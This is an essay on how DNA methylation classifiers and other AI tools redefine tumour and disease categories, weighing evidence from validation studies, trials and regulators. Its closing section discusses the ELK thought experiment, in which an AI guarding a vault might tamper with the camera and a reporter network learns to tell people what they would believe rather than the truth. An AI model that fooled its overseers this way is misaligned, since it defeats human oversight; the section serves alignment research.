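A molecular test can settle a dispute about one patient's tumour. Researchers have also used such a test to redefine brain tumour types. The World Health Organization (WHO) has since added some of the new types to its classification, the international standard that pathologists use to name tumours.

In 2016 that classification listed about 100 types of brain and spinal cord tumour, and pathologists often disagreed about which type a patient had. The diagnosis matters because surgery alone can cure some types, while others respond poorly to every treatment.

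### How researchers built the classifier

Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA. The pattern of tags in a tumour reflects both the kind of cell it grew from and the changes that came with the cancer. A laboratory chip measures the share of DNA copies that carry a tag at each of about 450,000 sites, giving a number between 0 and 1 for each site.

In *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (2018), Capper, Jones and colleagues measured methylation in 2,801 reference samples. They ran clustering algorithms within each recognised tumour type, then across types that look alike under the microscope, and repeated this until they settled on 82 tumour classes. Nine further classes covered normal brain and inflamed or reactive tissue. The table compares the tumour classes with the WHO scheme of the time.

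| Relation to the WHO scheme | Methylation classes |
|---|---|
| Same as one WHO type | 29 |
| Subdivision of one WHO type | 29 |
| Did not reproduce the WHO grades | 8 |
| Crossed the boundaries between WHO types | 11 |
| Absent from the WHO scheme | 5 |

Of the 82 classes, 58 either matched a WHO tumour type or were a subdivision of one. The 11 that crossed WHO boundaries are the clearest examples of different categories, because changing a cut-off could not reconcile them with the pathologists' scheme.

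Tissue slides contain traces of the hospital that prepared them, and methylation data could too. Capper and colleagues compared the clusters with the patients' age and sex, the source of the tissue, how it had been preserved and the date of the test, and found no sign that these explained the classes. Laboratories in Heidelberg and New York independently processed the same 53 tumours and got the same result for 51. The other two fell just short of a match at one of the laboratories.

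To classify new tumours, the researchers trained a random forest of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree tests a series of conditions, such as whether methylation at a particular site exceeds a certain level, and then assigns the tumour to one of the 91 classes. The share of trees that choose a class is hard to interpret directly, because 60% might be nearly conclusive for one class and doubtful for another. A second model therefore converts these shares into calibrated scores, which estimate the probability that a class is right. About one in ten tumours with a score of 0.9 should be misclassified.

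Capper and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9 for a match. For closely related classes, they added the scores. If a tumour scored 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10 for three classes in the same family, the total of 0.95 would count as a match to the family, and the 0.55 would be enough to assign the tumour to the first class.

When Capper and colleagues trained the random forest on two-thirds of the reference samples and tested it on the rest, it put 1.14% in the wrong family or class. But they had defined the classes using methylation data from all the samples, including the test samples. The low error rate therefore shows that the classes are easy to tell apart, but doesn't show that they are separate diseases. They acknowledge that they had no independent test set, because no other method could diagnose some of the new classes.

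### The classifier against pathologists

The researchers next ran the classifier alongside ordinary diagnosis. Of 1,155 new tumours, 51 had too little usable material. Pathologists diagnosed the other 1,104 using microscopes and standard molecular tests, without seeing the methylation results.

| Result | Tumours |
|---|---|
| Classifier and pathologists agreed | 838 (76%) |
| No class scored 0.9 or more | 127 (12%) |
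| Disagreed, and the diagnosis changed to fit the classifier | 129 (12%) |
| Disagreed, and the original diagnosis stood | 10 (1%) |

The changes were often important, because 92 of the 129 patients also got a new tumour grade, which measures how malignant the tumour is. The grade rose in 53 and fell in 39. Five other centres that had started using the classifier changed the diagnosis in 50 of 401 cases, also 12%, though the rate ranged from 6% to 25% between centres. The 1,104 tumours included unusually many rare and difficult cases referred by other hospitals, so 12% is probably too high for ordinary practice.

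### Weak points in the re-examination

The reviewers sided with the classifier in 93% of the disputes. However, they re-examined only the disputed cases, so they could not find mistakes that both methods made. If only 2% of the 838 agreed diagnoses were wrong, there would be about 17 shared mistakes, more than the ten cases in which the reviewers rejected the classifier's answer.

The pathologist looks at cells and the classifier uses chemical marks on DNA, so they probably share fewer mistakes than a radiologist and a model that read the same X-ray. Both can still be wrong if the surgeon removed an unrepresentative piece of the tumour.

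Some of the evidence in the review was less independent than it looks. The reviewers re-examined the slides and had further molecular tests, including gene sequencing and copy-number profiles, which show where a tumour has lost or gained stretches of chromosome. But Capper and colleagues calculated the copy-number profiles from the same chip as the methylation results. The methylation results use the proportion of tagged DNA at each site, while the copy-number profiles use the total signal. If a laboratory had swapped two patients' samples, both results would still describe the wrong patient and would appear to confirm each other. Gene sequencing of a fresh sample would expose the swap. Capper and colleagues also do not say that the reviewers were unaware of the classifier's answer.

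Other changes depended on how the reviewers defined the disease. They reclassified several astrocytomas without a mutation in the IDH genes as glioblastoma, the most malignant type of glioma. Other research groups had recently come to the same view of such tumours. But a pathologist who defined glioblastoma by its appearance could have accepted every test result and kept the original diagnosis. The patients' later survival would be a fairer test, but Capper and colleagues did not report it for the 129.

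### A blinded review in Sweden

Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues (2022), in *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, avoided two of these problems. They invited every child in Sweden newly diagnosed with a brain or spinal tumour between 2017 and 2020, so difficult cases were not over-represented. They had enough tissue from 240 children. The neuropathologist who re-examined the disputed tumours saw neither the original report nor the classifier's result.

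With a slightly lower cut-off of 0.84, the classifier gave a confident result for 187 of the 240 children. The result matched the original diagnosis in 165 and was a different tumour in 14 (6% of the 240). The neuropathologist's diagnosis supported the classifier in all 14, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion extends down to 77%. Two cancer specialists judged that the new diagnosis would have changed the treatment or follow-up of 11 of these 14 children.

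This is better evidence than the German review, but "all 14" is a generous count. Six of the original diagnoses were vague, such as "low-grade tumour" with no type given, so the classifier supplied missing detail rather than contradicting them. Schepke and colleagues also counted as agreement two cases in which the classifier chose pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma and the neuropathologist diagnosed epithelioid glioblastoma, a more malignant tumour with a similar methylation pattern. The neuropathologist was also a co-author of the 2018 study, although the blinding limits how much that could have mattered. Nobody re-examined the 165 cases in which the classifier and the original pathologists agreed.

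The classifier also confidently labelled eight of the tumours as non-tumour brain tissue. Brain scans showed a tumour in all of these children, but only 15% to 50% of the cells in the samples were tumour cells. Schepke and colleagues treated the eight results as uninformative, which is reasonable in a hospital, where no doctor would dismiss a tumour visible on a scan. But if we count them as mistakes, the classifier was right in 14 of 22 confident disagreements (64%).

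In one of the 14 cases, pathologists had called the tumour "undifferentiated", and the classifier identified it as an infantile hemispheric glioma. That result led the doctors to order more tests, which found a fusion involving the gene ROS1, a change typical of this tumour. Whether sequencing detects a fusion doesn't depend on what anyone calls the tumour, so it is stronger evidence for the classifier's diagnosis than another look at the slide.

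### The 2026 version and patients' survival

Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues describe version 12.8 of the classifier in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, published in print in February 2026. They trained it on 7,495 samples, and it has 184 subclasses, including those for non-tumour tissue, compared with 91 classes in 2018. In cross-validation it chose the right subclass 95% of the time, and most of its errors were between closely related subclasses. Sill and colleagues note that most of the newest subdivisions do not yet affect treatment.

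They also grade the evidence for each subclass. The top grade means the subclass is identical to a type in the 2021 WHO classification. The lowest means the only evidence is a cluster of points on a plot of methylation data.

Some tumours that matched no class in 2018 now have one. Two of the 127 unmatched tumours in Capper and colleagues' study, both from girls, had similar methylation patterns and many extra copies of a short stretch of chromosome 6 that contains the gene PLAGL1. No other tumour in the study had these extra copies. Version 12.8 of the classifier includes a class for embryonal tumours with extra copies of PLAGL1 or a close relative, and the two girls probably had that disease.

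To compare the new version with the old one, Sill and colleagues selected the 97,213 samples in their database to which version 12.8 gave a score of at least 0.7. The old version reached that score on 82% of them. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the selection guaranteed the new version a 100% success rate and left out any sample that only the old version could classify. Schepke and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the original version and version 12.5, a predecessor of 12.8, on all 240 Swedish tumours. The original confidently classified 78% of them, and version 12.5 classified 87%.

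Sill and colleagues also conclude that version 12.8 outperforms conventional diagnosis under the WHO scheme, but they give no figure that directly compares the accuracy of the two. Their best evidence comes from MNP 2.0, a German study of more than 1,200 children with newly diagnosed tumours, in which central pathologists and molecular laboratories worked without seeing each other's results. Of 96 tumours that pathologists had called high-grade gliomas, version 12.8 assigned 22%, or about 21, to a lower-grade class with high confidence. The MNP 2.0 researchers had found that children whose tumours were reclassified in this way did better than expected for a high-grade glioma, over a median follow-up of two and a half years.

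That result favours the classifier, but it comes from a small group followed for a short time, and slow-growing tumours can recur much later. It also doesn't show whether the classifier is right when it moves a tumour from a low grade to a high one.

The other survival data are weaker. Sill and colleagues plotted separate survival curves for the subclasses of 80 ependymomas, tumours that resemble the lining of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Each of the 15 groups had only 2 to 11 children, too few to show whether survival differs between subclasses. For meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain, they cite a score that predicted patients' risk significantly better than the WHO grade alone. The score combines methylation, chromosome changes and the WHO grade itself, so the result shows that methylation adds information to the grade, but not that it can replace it.

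Eight of the researchers, including Sill, co-founded the company that sells the classifier. Independent comparisons would therefore carry more weight.

### Confident mistakes and tumours without a class

Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, tested samples from 96 children at a hospital in Qatar. They used the Heidelberg classifier, which Capper's group developed, and another from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ten of the children had brain lesions that were not tumours. The NIH classifier labelled three of these lesions as low-grade glioma with high confidence. The three were a knot of abnormal blood vessels, a lesion caused by the genetic disease tuberous sclerosis, and a patch of malformed brain tissue. A second look at the slides confirmed that none was a glioma. A doctor who trusted the label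 could have given a child unnecessary cancer treatment.

The Heidelberg classifier did not make these mistakes. It gave most of the ten lesions low scores, and every score above 0.3 was for normal tissue. A classifier can choose only among the classes it has learned, so its safety with unfamiliar tissue depends on giving a low score when none of those classes fits.

The Qatari team also studied 75 brain tumours. In four or five of them (the paper gives both figures), the classifiers' high-confidence results contradicted the pathologists' diagnosis, and the team kept the original diagnosis every time.

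| Study | Confident disputes over tumour type | Decided for the classifier | Reviewers blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capper and colleagues | 139 | 129 | Not stated |
| Schepke and colleagues | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| Moosa and colleagues | 4 or 5 | 0 | Not stated |

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If the Qatari reviewers had been as likely as the German ones to accept the classifier's answer, they would have rejected it in all four cases about 1 time in 37,000. The two groups may have reviewed different kinds of disputed tumour. They may also have weighed the evidence differently, since the German team was judging a classifier it had built and the Qatari hospital was judging its own diagnoses. A blinded review of both sets of tumours by the same panel would help distinguish these explanations.

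The two classifiers agreed on the broad tumour group in 74 of the 75 cases, but they use the same measurements, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, both classified one tumour as a ganglioglioma, but the pathologists had diagnosed a pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma and kept that diagnosis after review.

A classifier can also fail to match a tumour to any class. *Limitations of DNA Methylation Profiling in High-Grade Gliomas* (Milani, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three women with high-grade gliomas that neither the Heidelberg nor the NIH classifier could place. At least 60% of the cells in each sample were tumour cells, so poor samples are not an obvious explanation. One tumour came close to a recognised class but lacked its typical mutations. The paper argues that the result left the doctors less certain than before, and that such uncertainty can delay treatment.

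They put the share of tumours that remain unclassifiable at 8% to 15%, but Sill and colleagues think that few entirely new types are left to find, because the number of newly identified classes has levelled off. Both could be right if most unmatched tumours are poor samples or unusual examples of known types. Three patients are too few to settle the question. An unmatched result is less dangerous than a confident false one, because it gives the doctor a reason to keep looking.

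### When the reference standard includes the classifier

The 2021 WHO classification lists methylation profiling as a desirable or essential test for several tumour types. For a few, such as high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, doctors cannot make the diagnosis without it. As a result, the classifier's agreement with the WHO diagnosis is now weaker evidence that it is right.

Suppose pathologists assign 100 tumours to type A, and the classifier puts 12 of them in type B. The two agree on 88%. If the WHO then defines type B by its methylation pattern, agreement rises to 100%, although neither the tumours nor the classifier's answers have changed.

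High-grade astrocytoma with piloid features is an example of this. In 2018 Capper and colleagues' classifier included it as "anaplastic pilocytic astrocytoma", one of the five classes that did not exist in the WHO scheme. The WHO recognised the disease under its new name in 2021, and Sill and colleagues now give the class their top evidence grade because it matches the WHO type. Patients' outcomes can confirm the class independently, which that match cannot. Milani and colleagues report that people with this tumour fare worse than those with ordinary pilocytic astrocytoma but better than those with the common type of glioblastoma.

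The methylation classes are also becoming training labels for other models. Methylation tests need expensive equipment and take about two weeks, so Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026, *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*) trained a model, Hetairos, to predict the result from an ordinary tissue slide. They labelled the tumours with version 12.8 of the methylation classifier, merged its subclasses into 102 subtypes, and treated these as ground truth. In routine use, Hetairos cut the wait for a result from 12 days to 12 minutes.

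When Hetairos and five neuropathologists diagnosed tumours from slides alone, Hetairos had an accuracy of 68% and the neuropathologists 30%. The choice of categories may explain part of this gap. Hetairos had learned from thousands of slides with methylation labels, while the neuropathologists had to recognise some types that researchers had originally defined with a test they were not allowed to use.

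Hetairos could be very useful in hospitals that cannot afford methylation testing. But it was trained on the methylation classifier's labels, including the wrong ones, so its agreement with that classifier is not new evidence for the classes.

In internal validation, Hetairos's first choice differed from the methylation result for 25% of the tumours. Jin and colleagues counted all of these as Hetairos's errors, and most of them probably were. But the methylation classifier was itself judged against pathologists' diagnoses in 2018, and 139 of its confident results contradicted them. Gene sequencing and patient follow-up could show whether Hetairos was right about any of the 25%.

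## Deciding whether to adopt the new category

Adopting a more accurate disease category can still harm patients, usually through *overdiagnosis*, which means finding disease that would never have harmed the patient. Suppose 100 patients have small tumours that pathologists called benign but a model correctly classifies as cancer. Without treatment, 10 of these patients would eventually become seriously ill. Surgery would prevent 6 of those illnesses, but 8% of the people who have it suffer a serious complication. Operating on all 100 patients would therefore prevent 6 serious illnesses and cause 8 serious complications.

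Overdiagnosis can also make a new category look successful. If 60 of the 100 patients in the old category are alive after five years, the survival rate is 60%. Adding 50 people with harmless tumours, all of whom survive, raises it to 110 out of 150, or 73%, although nobody has lived any longer.

### Early cancer has no agreed standard

In 2019 Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, who studies cancer screening, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning can't supply a standard that medicine lacks. Doctors and patients care whether a tumour will cause symptoms and death if nobody treats it, but pathologists define cancer by how the tissue looks at one moment. A model trained on pathologists' labels learns their definition. Adamson and Welch wrote, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that the model's diagnoses will be more consistent than pathologists'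 but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth".

Adamson and Welch gave two reasons why AI could increase overdiagnosis. First, reading tissue by computer is fast and cheap, so doctors may order more tests (Riboldi, 2020, *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*). Second, AI will find subtler abnormalities on scans, which they expect to lead to more biopsies of borderline tissue (*Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Miami Herald).

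One proposal is to have a diverse panel of pathologists label each biopsy, and to train models on three categories: everyone says cancer, everyone says no cancer, and the panel disagrees. Doctors could consider gentler treatment for patients in the third category, and researchers could study how those tumours develop.

The middle category would show where pathologists disagree, but the number of lesions in it depends on how many pathologists are on the panel. If each pathologist independently calls a certain kind of lesion cancer 90% of the time, a panel of three will be unanimous about 73% of such lesions and a panel of ten about only 35%. The category also reflects how hard a lesion is to classify, which is different from how dangerous it is. Adamson and Welch think patients should be more optimistic when pathologists disagree. That is plausible, but a tumour that every pathologist calls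 cancer isn't necessarily dangerous.

The best reply to Adamson and Welch is that a model doesn't have to learn from pathologists' labels. The ArteraAI Prostate software, for example, estimates a patient's risk from prostate biopsy slides. According to the FDA's review, its developers trained it on patients' outcomes, including 1,133 cases of cancer spreading to distant parts of the body and 931 deaths from the disease. They then tested it on 886 other patients, all of whom pathologists had diagnosed with cancer. Within ten years the cancer had spread in 28.1% of those the model rated high-risk and 3.3% of those it rated low-risk.

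So a model can learn something closer to what Adamson and Welch say matters. It can't fully solve their problem, because most patients in such datasets were treated, which hides how their tumours would have developed without treatment. The model's "low risk" rating may also mean different levels of risk for different groups of patients. The cancer spread in 9.0% of African American patients rated low-risk, compared with 2.9% of other patients with that rating, though the study included only 72 African American patients.

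### Small clots and old treatment trials

More sensitive tests for blood clots have raised the same problem. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) discusses a trial in patients with suspected leg clots. One group had repeated ultrasound scans. The other had an ultrasound and a blood test, followed by venography (an X-ray of the veins taken with injected dye) if the scan was normal but the blood test was positive. The second approach found 4% more clots, but the patients did no better. Rodger and colleagues think the extra clots were mostly small ones in the calf that didn't matter. But a few may have been dangerous, and a trial could easily miss the benefit of treating so few people.

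Clots in the lungs provide evidence on a larger scale. CT scans, which can show very small clots, came into wide use in the United States after 1998. Wiener, Schwartz and Woloshin reported in 2011 that diagnoses rose from 62 to 112 per 100,000 adults between 1998 and 2006, while deaths from lung clots hardly changed (from 12.3 to 11.9 per 100,000). Complications linked to blood-thinning drugs rose from 3.1 to 5.3 per 100,000. The share of diagnosed patients who died in hospital fell from 12.1% to 7.8%, as expected if many of the additional clots found were mild. National trends can't prove that they were, because clots might have become more common while treatment improved.

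Old treatment trials may not cover the patients whom a new test adds, such as those diagnosed with myeloma at 8% abnormal plasma cells instead of 10%. Lord, Irwig and Simes argued in 2006 that accuracy figures are enough to evaluate a new test when it finds the same cases more safely or with fewer false alarms. When it finds additional cases, researchers may need a new trial.

*Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues) gives two assumptions behind applying the old trials' results to the new patients. The treatment must reduce their risk by about the same proportion, and their risk without treatment must be high enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a dangerous clot and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. In patients with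 a 20% risk of a clot, treating 100 people prevents 10 clots and causes 2 bleeds. If the new test finds patients with a 2% risk, treating 100 of them prevents 1 clot and still causes 2 bleeds.

A new category can also remove patients from treatment, for example when the methylation classifier moves a child's brain tumour from a high grade to a low one. The old trials included patients like these, but the published results are averages over all participants. If the hospitals kept the tissue, researchers can reclassify it and find out whether the treatment helped the patients the new category would leave out.

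### Randomising only the disputed patients

Rodger and colleagues imagine a device that ignores harmless clots but finds small ones that will grow. It would look insensitive when scored against venography, and hospitals might abandon it. But a randomised trial could show that patients did better with it.

The obvious trial design is to assign half the patients to each test and treat them according to the result. This is very inefficient because most patients would get the same diagnosis, and so the same treatment, from either test. Rodger and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Patrick Bossuyt and others, in which every patient has both tests. If the results agree, doctors treat the patient as usual. If they disagree, doctors follow one of the two diagnoses, chosen at random.

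Suppose a model and a panel disagree about 7% of patients, as in the example of the 1,000 patients. Among disputed patients, 30% have a bad outcome if doctors follow the panel and 20% if they follow the model. Among all the others the rate is 20% either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each half of a trial needs about

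$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. The two designs compare as follows.

| | Randomise everyone | Randomise disputed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes, following the panel | 20.7% | 30% |
| Bad outcomes, following the model | 20.0% | 20% |
| Patients randomised | about 104,000 | about 580 |
| Patients tested | about 104,000 | about 8,300 |

Including patients on whom the AI and the experts agree shrinks the difference in outcome rates from 10 percentage points to 0.7. The sample-size formula divides by the square of this difference, so making it about 14 times smaller means the trial needs roughly 200 times as many patients. The actual figure here is about 180, because the outcome rates also change slightly. The smaller trial, which includes only disputed patients, still has to test 8,300 people to find 580 of them.

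Researchers should plan to analyse the people the model adds to the category separately from the people it removes, which requires more patients. If the model is right about the first group but wrong about the second, the benefit and the harm could cancel out in the combined result.

Rodger and colleagues object that doctors and patients would know the diagnosis was in dispute, which could affect who agrees to take part and how doctors treat them. They also point out that patients with disputed diagnoses may differ from other patients, so the result may not generalise. This second objection matters less here, because they are the only patients whose treatment would change if doctors adopted the new category.

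Another design in the same paper deals with the first objection. Every patient has both tests, but doctors see only one of the results, chosen at random. If researchers compare outcomes only in patients whose results differed, they need no more patients than before, and the doctors treating those patients don't know that the results conflict. Hiding a result is ethical only while experts don't know which test is better for patients.

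### How troponin changed the definition of a heart attack

Cardiologists have already made a change of this kind. Under the World Health Organization's older criteria, a diagnosis of heart attack required two of three findings: typical symptoms, changes on the ECG, and a rise in enzymes such as creatine kinase, which damaged muscle releases into the blood. But creatine kinase also comes from other muscles, and even its more heart-specific form, CK-MB, misses small amounts of heart damage. Tests for cardiac troponin, a protein from heart muscle, are more specific and detect much smaller injuries.

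During the 1990s researchers found that patients with raised troponin, including many with normal enzymes, were more likely to die. In 1999 Hamm and colleagues measured troponin in stored blood from a completed trial of an anti-clotting drug, and found that the drug helped patients with raised troponin but gave no clear benefit to the rest. In 2000 a joint committee of the European Society of Cardiology and the American College of Cardiology made troponin the preferred marker. A rise now counted as a heart attack if the patient also had symptoms, ECG changes or other signs of a poor blood supply to the heart.

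The number of diagnosed heart attacks rose at once. In a county in Minnesota, Roger and colleagues reported in 2006 that troponin identified 74% more heart attacks than creatine kinase and 41% more than CK-MB. Anyone comparing heart attack rates before and after 2000 has to allow for this. The average diagnosed patient was also less ill, so the death rate per heart attack could fall without any improvement in treatment.

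Whether patients benefited depends on which extension of the category we look at. Mills and colleagues (2011) studied an Edinburgh hospital that lowered its troponin cut-off from 0.20 to 0.05 nanograms per millilitre. Among patients whose levels were between the two cut-offs, the share who died or had another heart attack within a year fell from 39% before the change to 21% after it. The drop was large, but the study wasn't randomised, so other improvements in care may explain part of it.

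Shah and colleagues (2018) evaluated an even more sensitive troponin test in a trial of 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. Each hospital switched to the new test at a randomly assigned time. Before the switch, the laboratory ran the new test but hid the result from doctors, so the researchers could identify the patients in both periods whom only the new test classified as having heart damage. There were 1,771 of them. Within a year, 15% of those treated before the switch had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 12% of those treated after it. This small advantage disappeared after adjustment for other differences (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.61).

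Only about a third of these newly detected patients had a classic heart attack, caused by a clot in a diseased artery. Many of the others had heart damage from a different illness, for which the standard heart attack drugs may do little. Cardiologists responded by subdividing the category. Since 2007 the international definition has separated classic heart attacks from those caused by an imbalance between the heart's oxygen supply and demand. The 2018 version put more emphasis on "myocardial injury", which is heart damage without a heart attack.

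### A fatty liver tool that applies the existing scale

Regulators have begun to accept measurements made by AI, but so far mostly where the disease category stays the same. For example, the AI tool AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver causes inflammation and scarring. Drug companies rely on these biopsies to decide who can enter a MASH trial and whether the drug worked, but pathologists often score the same biopsy differently.

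On 27 February 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology*. The opinion allows drug companies to use the tool in mid-stage and late-stage trials, as an aid to a single central pathologist. The tool scores fat, inflammation, swollen liver cells and scarring. The pathologist first checks that the sample is usable, then accepts or rejects each score. The slides must be scanned on one particular model of scanner. The FDA qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, also for clinical trials, and likewise leaves pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation.

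AIM-NASH's developers validated it against a consensus label from two pathologists, with a third deciding when they disagreed. It agreed with that label about as well as individual pathologists did on fat and scarring, and better than they did on inflammation and swollen cells, the two features that pathologists score least consistently. The EMA expects that more consistent scores will let companies run trials with fewer patients. That expectation is reasonable even if the scale is imperfect, because random scoring errors make it harder to see a difference between a drug and a placebo.

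But AIM-NASH's developers used pathologists' scores both to train it on the scale and to test it. The regulators have therefore accepted a more consistent way of applying an existing standard. We can't tell from their decisions what evidence they would want for a model that divided liver disease differently.

### A prostate model tested in completed trials

A model for prostate cancer offers a new way to divide patients, into those who will benefit from a treatment and those who won't. Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer often also take drugs that block male hormones. These drugs make the cancer less likely to spread, but they can weaken muscles and bones, and most of these men wouldn't develop distant spread even without them. No pathologist could label a slide "will benefit", because each man either takes the drugs or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes.

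*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on biopsy slides and clinical data to estimate this benefit. In the training data, the patients who had taken hormone drugs came from one trial and those who hadn't came from another, so the model might have learned differences between the trials rather than the effect of the drugs.

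They then finalized the model and gave it to independent statisticians, who applied it to 1,594 men from a third trial. That trial had randomly assigned which men took the drugs for four months, which makes it a fair test. The men were typically followed for almost 15 years.

| Model's prediction | Men | Cancer spread within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Radiotherapy and hormone drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
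| Will benefit | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| Little or no benefit | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% |

Doctors would need to treat about 10 men in the first group to prevent one case of distant spread, compared with about 200 in the second. If the prediction were unrelated to benefit, a contrast this strong would arise about 1 time in 100. The two groups had similar tumour stages and blood markers, so the model wasn't simply reproducing the usual risk categories.

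The result is less certain for the men it would spare from the drugs. The data are compatible with the drugs preventing up to 3.7 cases of distant spread per 100 men in that group, a benefit some patients would consider worthwhile. Spratt and colleagues found no clear evidence that the drugs' effect on overall survival differed between the groups, but 78% of the deaths were from causes other than prostate cancer, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

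Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since run a similar test of a related model with a different drug, abiraterone, in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*. They applied the model to 1,137 men with very high-risk cancer from two completed trials. Among those with the highest scores, adding abiraterone raised the share alive without distant spread after five years from 62% to 81%. Among the others, the share rose only from 82% to 84%.

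Artera, the company that sells the test, says that only 25% of these patients benefited meaningfully and that up to 75% could avoid the drug. The 25% comes largely from the cut-off, which the researchers set in advance to select roughly the top quarter of scores. Among the other men, the data are compatible with the drug doing anything from reducing the rate of death or distant spread by 37% to increasing it by 9%.

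Completed trials are a fast and cheap way to test a new category, since their patients have already been randomly assigned to treatments and followed for a long time. But not every hospital kept its slides, and the treatments may be out of date. Both analyses also came after the trials had ended. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* describes such models as promising but not yet fully ready for use, partly because old trial collections may not reflect how hospitals prepare and scan tissue today.

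The FDA's authorisation of ArteraAI Prostate, in an order of 31 July 2025, is narrower than these results. It covers estimates of the risk that the cancer will spread or cause death within ten years, but not predictions of who will benefit from a drug, although Artera's commercial test also reports those. The authorised version uses only the slide, while the models in both trial analyses also used clinical data, so the trial results may not apply to it.

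### Four steps for replacing a standard

White and colleagues found four steps in the small literature on replacing a reference standard. These steps can be applied to the survival-trained model that splits "acinar" lung tumours in two.

1. *Define the purpose.* If doctors want to know who needs chemotherapy after surgery, the new boundary should be judged on that. A registry that counts tumour types over decades may have good reason to keep the old one.
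2. *Show that the current standard is imperfect.* Disagreement among pathologists is one sign. A large difference in survival between two halves of the same category is better evidence that the boundary is in the wrong place.
3. *Compare the candidates.* Researchers need disputed tumours from hospitals that supplied no training data, and a fair umpire. They should also include simpler rivals, such as a genetic test or a rule based on the patient's age and tumour size.
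4. *Decide whether adoption will improve patients' care.* If both halves of the category would get the same treatment, the split may be true but have little practical value. If treatment would change, someone has to show that the change helps.

White and colleagues found six studies that set up a new standard for a particular disease, and five of them combined several tests into a composite. Glasziou and colleagues recommend focusing on the consequences of the decision rather than on estimates of accuracy, so the fourth step is the most important.

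The decision should rest with a committee of specialists rather than a single hospital or the model's developer, who usually has a financial interest in it. Such committees redefined the heart attack, and the World Health Organization decided which methylation classes to recognise. A committee can also weigh the disruption, since doctors have to relearn the category and older trials become harder to interpret.

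### What to do with patients in the meantime

Deciding whether to adopt a new category takes years, and hospitals will have patients with disputed diagnoses in the meantime. The safest course is to report the established diagnosis first and the model's category separately, marked as provisional. Merging them into one diagnosis would hide the dispute from the treating doctor and from later researchers. Similarly, the FDA's order on ArteraAI Prostate requires doctors to use the software alongside a complete standard evaluation and prohibits them from using it to make the diagnosis.

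Doctors should treat a patient by the established category unless there is evidence that similar patients do better when treated by the new one. A disputed result can still justify another test if that test is safe, as it did for the Swedish child whose doctors then found a ROS1 fusion.

The hospital also needs to lock the model's version and record it with every result. Retraining can unintentionally move a category's boundary, so outcomes collected under two versions may describe different groups of patients. The EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH covers only the locked version. Drug companies must document even minor changes when they apply for approval, and the agency may need to reassess the tool after major ones. If the hospital keeps the original images, it can run a new version on them and see which patients change category.

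Finally, someone has to record the treatment and outcomes of patients in both directions of disagreement, and of a sample of patients whose labels agree. Both labels should stay in the record even after a committee adopts the new category, so that researchers can tell a real increase in the disease from a change in its definition. A single hospital will rarely see enough disputed patients to learn much. Ten hospitals that each tested 1,000 patients a year, with the same 7% in dispute, could find the 580 patients needed for the example trial in about ten months, if every eligible patient agreed to take part.

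## What this means for supervising AI that exceeds its supervisors

When a patient's diagnosis is disputed, a hospital can record both answers and wait to see what happens, but a developer training an AI system has to decide now which answer to reward. Either choice has drawbacks.

The panel in the example mislabelled 70 of 1,000 patients. Rewarding agreement with the panel penalises the perfect model on exactly those 70, so further training would teach it the panel's mistakes. Accepting the model's answer in every dispute corrects all 70 labels if the model is perfect, but if it is the noisy copy, most of the changes replace a right label with a wrong one.

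The same problem arises with AI systems that write software or assess legal arguments, once they are more accurate than the people who grade them. Weak-to-strong generalization only partly solves it, because a model can average out its supervisors' random mistakes but tends to learn the ones they share.

### Reporting a finding or predicting the supervisor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to explain how a model could learn the wrong skill from people's labels. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must take the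 tampering into account to get the video right, so the information is somewhere in its internal calculations, even though nobody can see it in the video.

The developers could get the information out by adding a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the reporter is needed. If the training labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because only it reproduces them.

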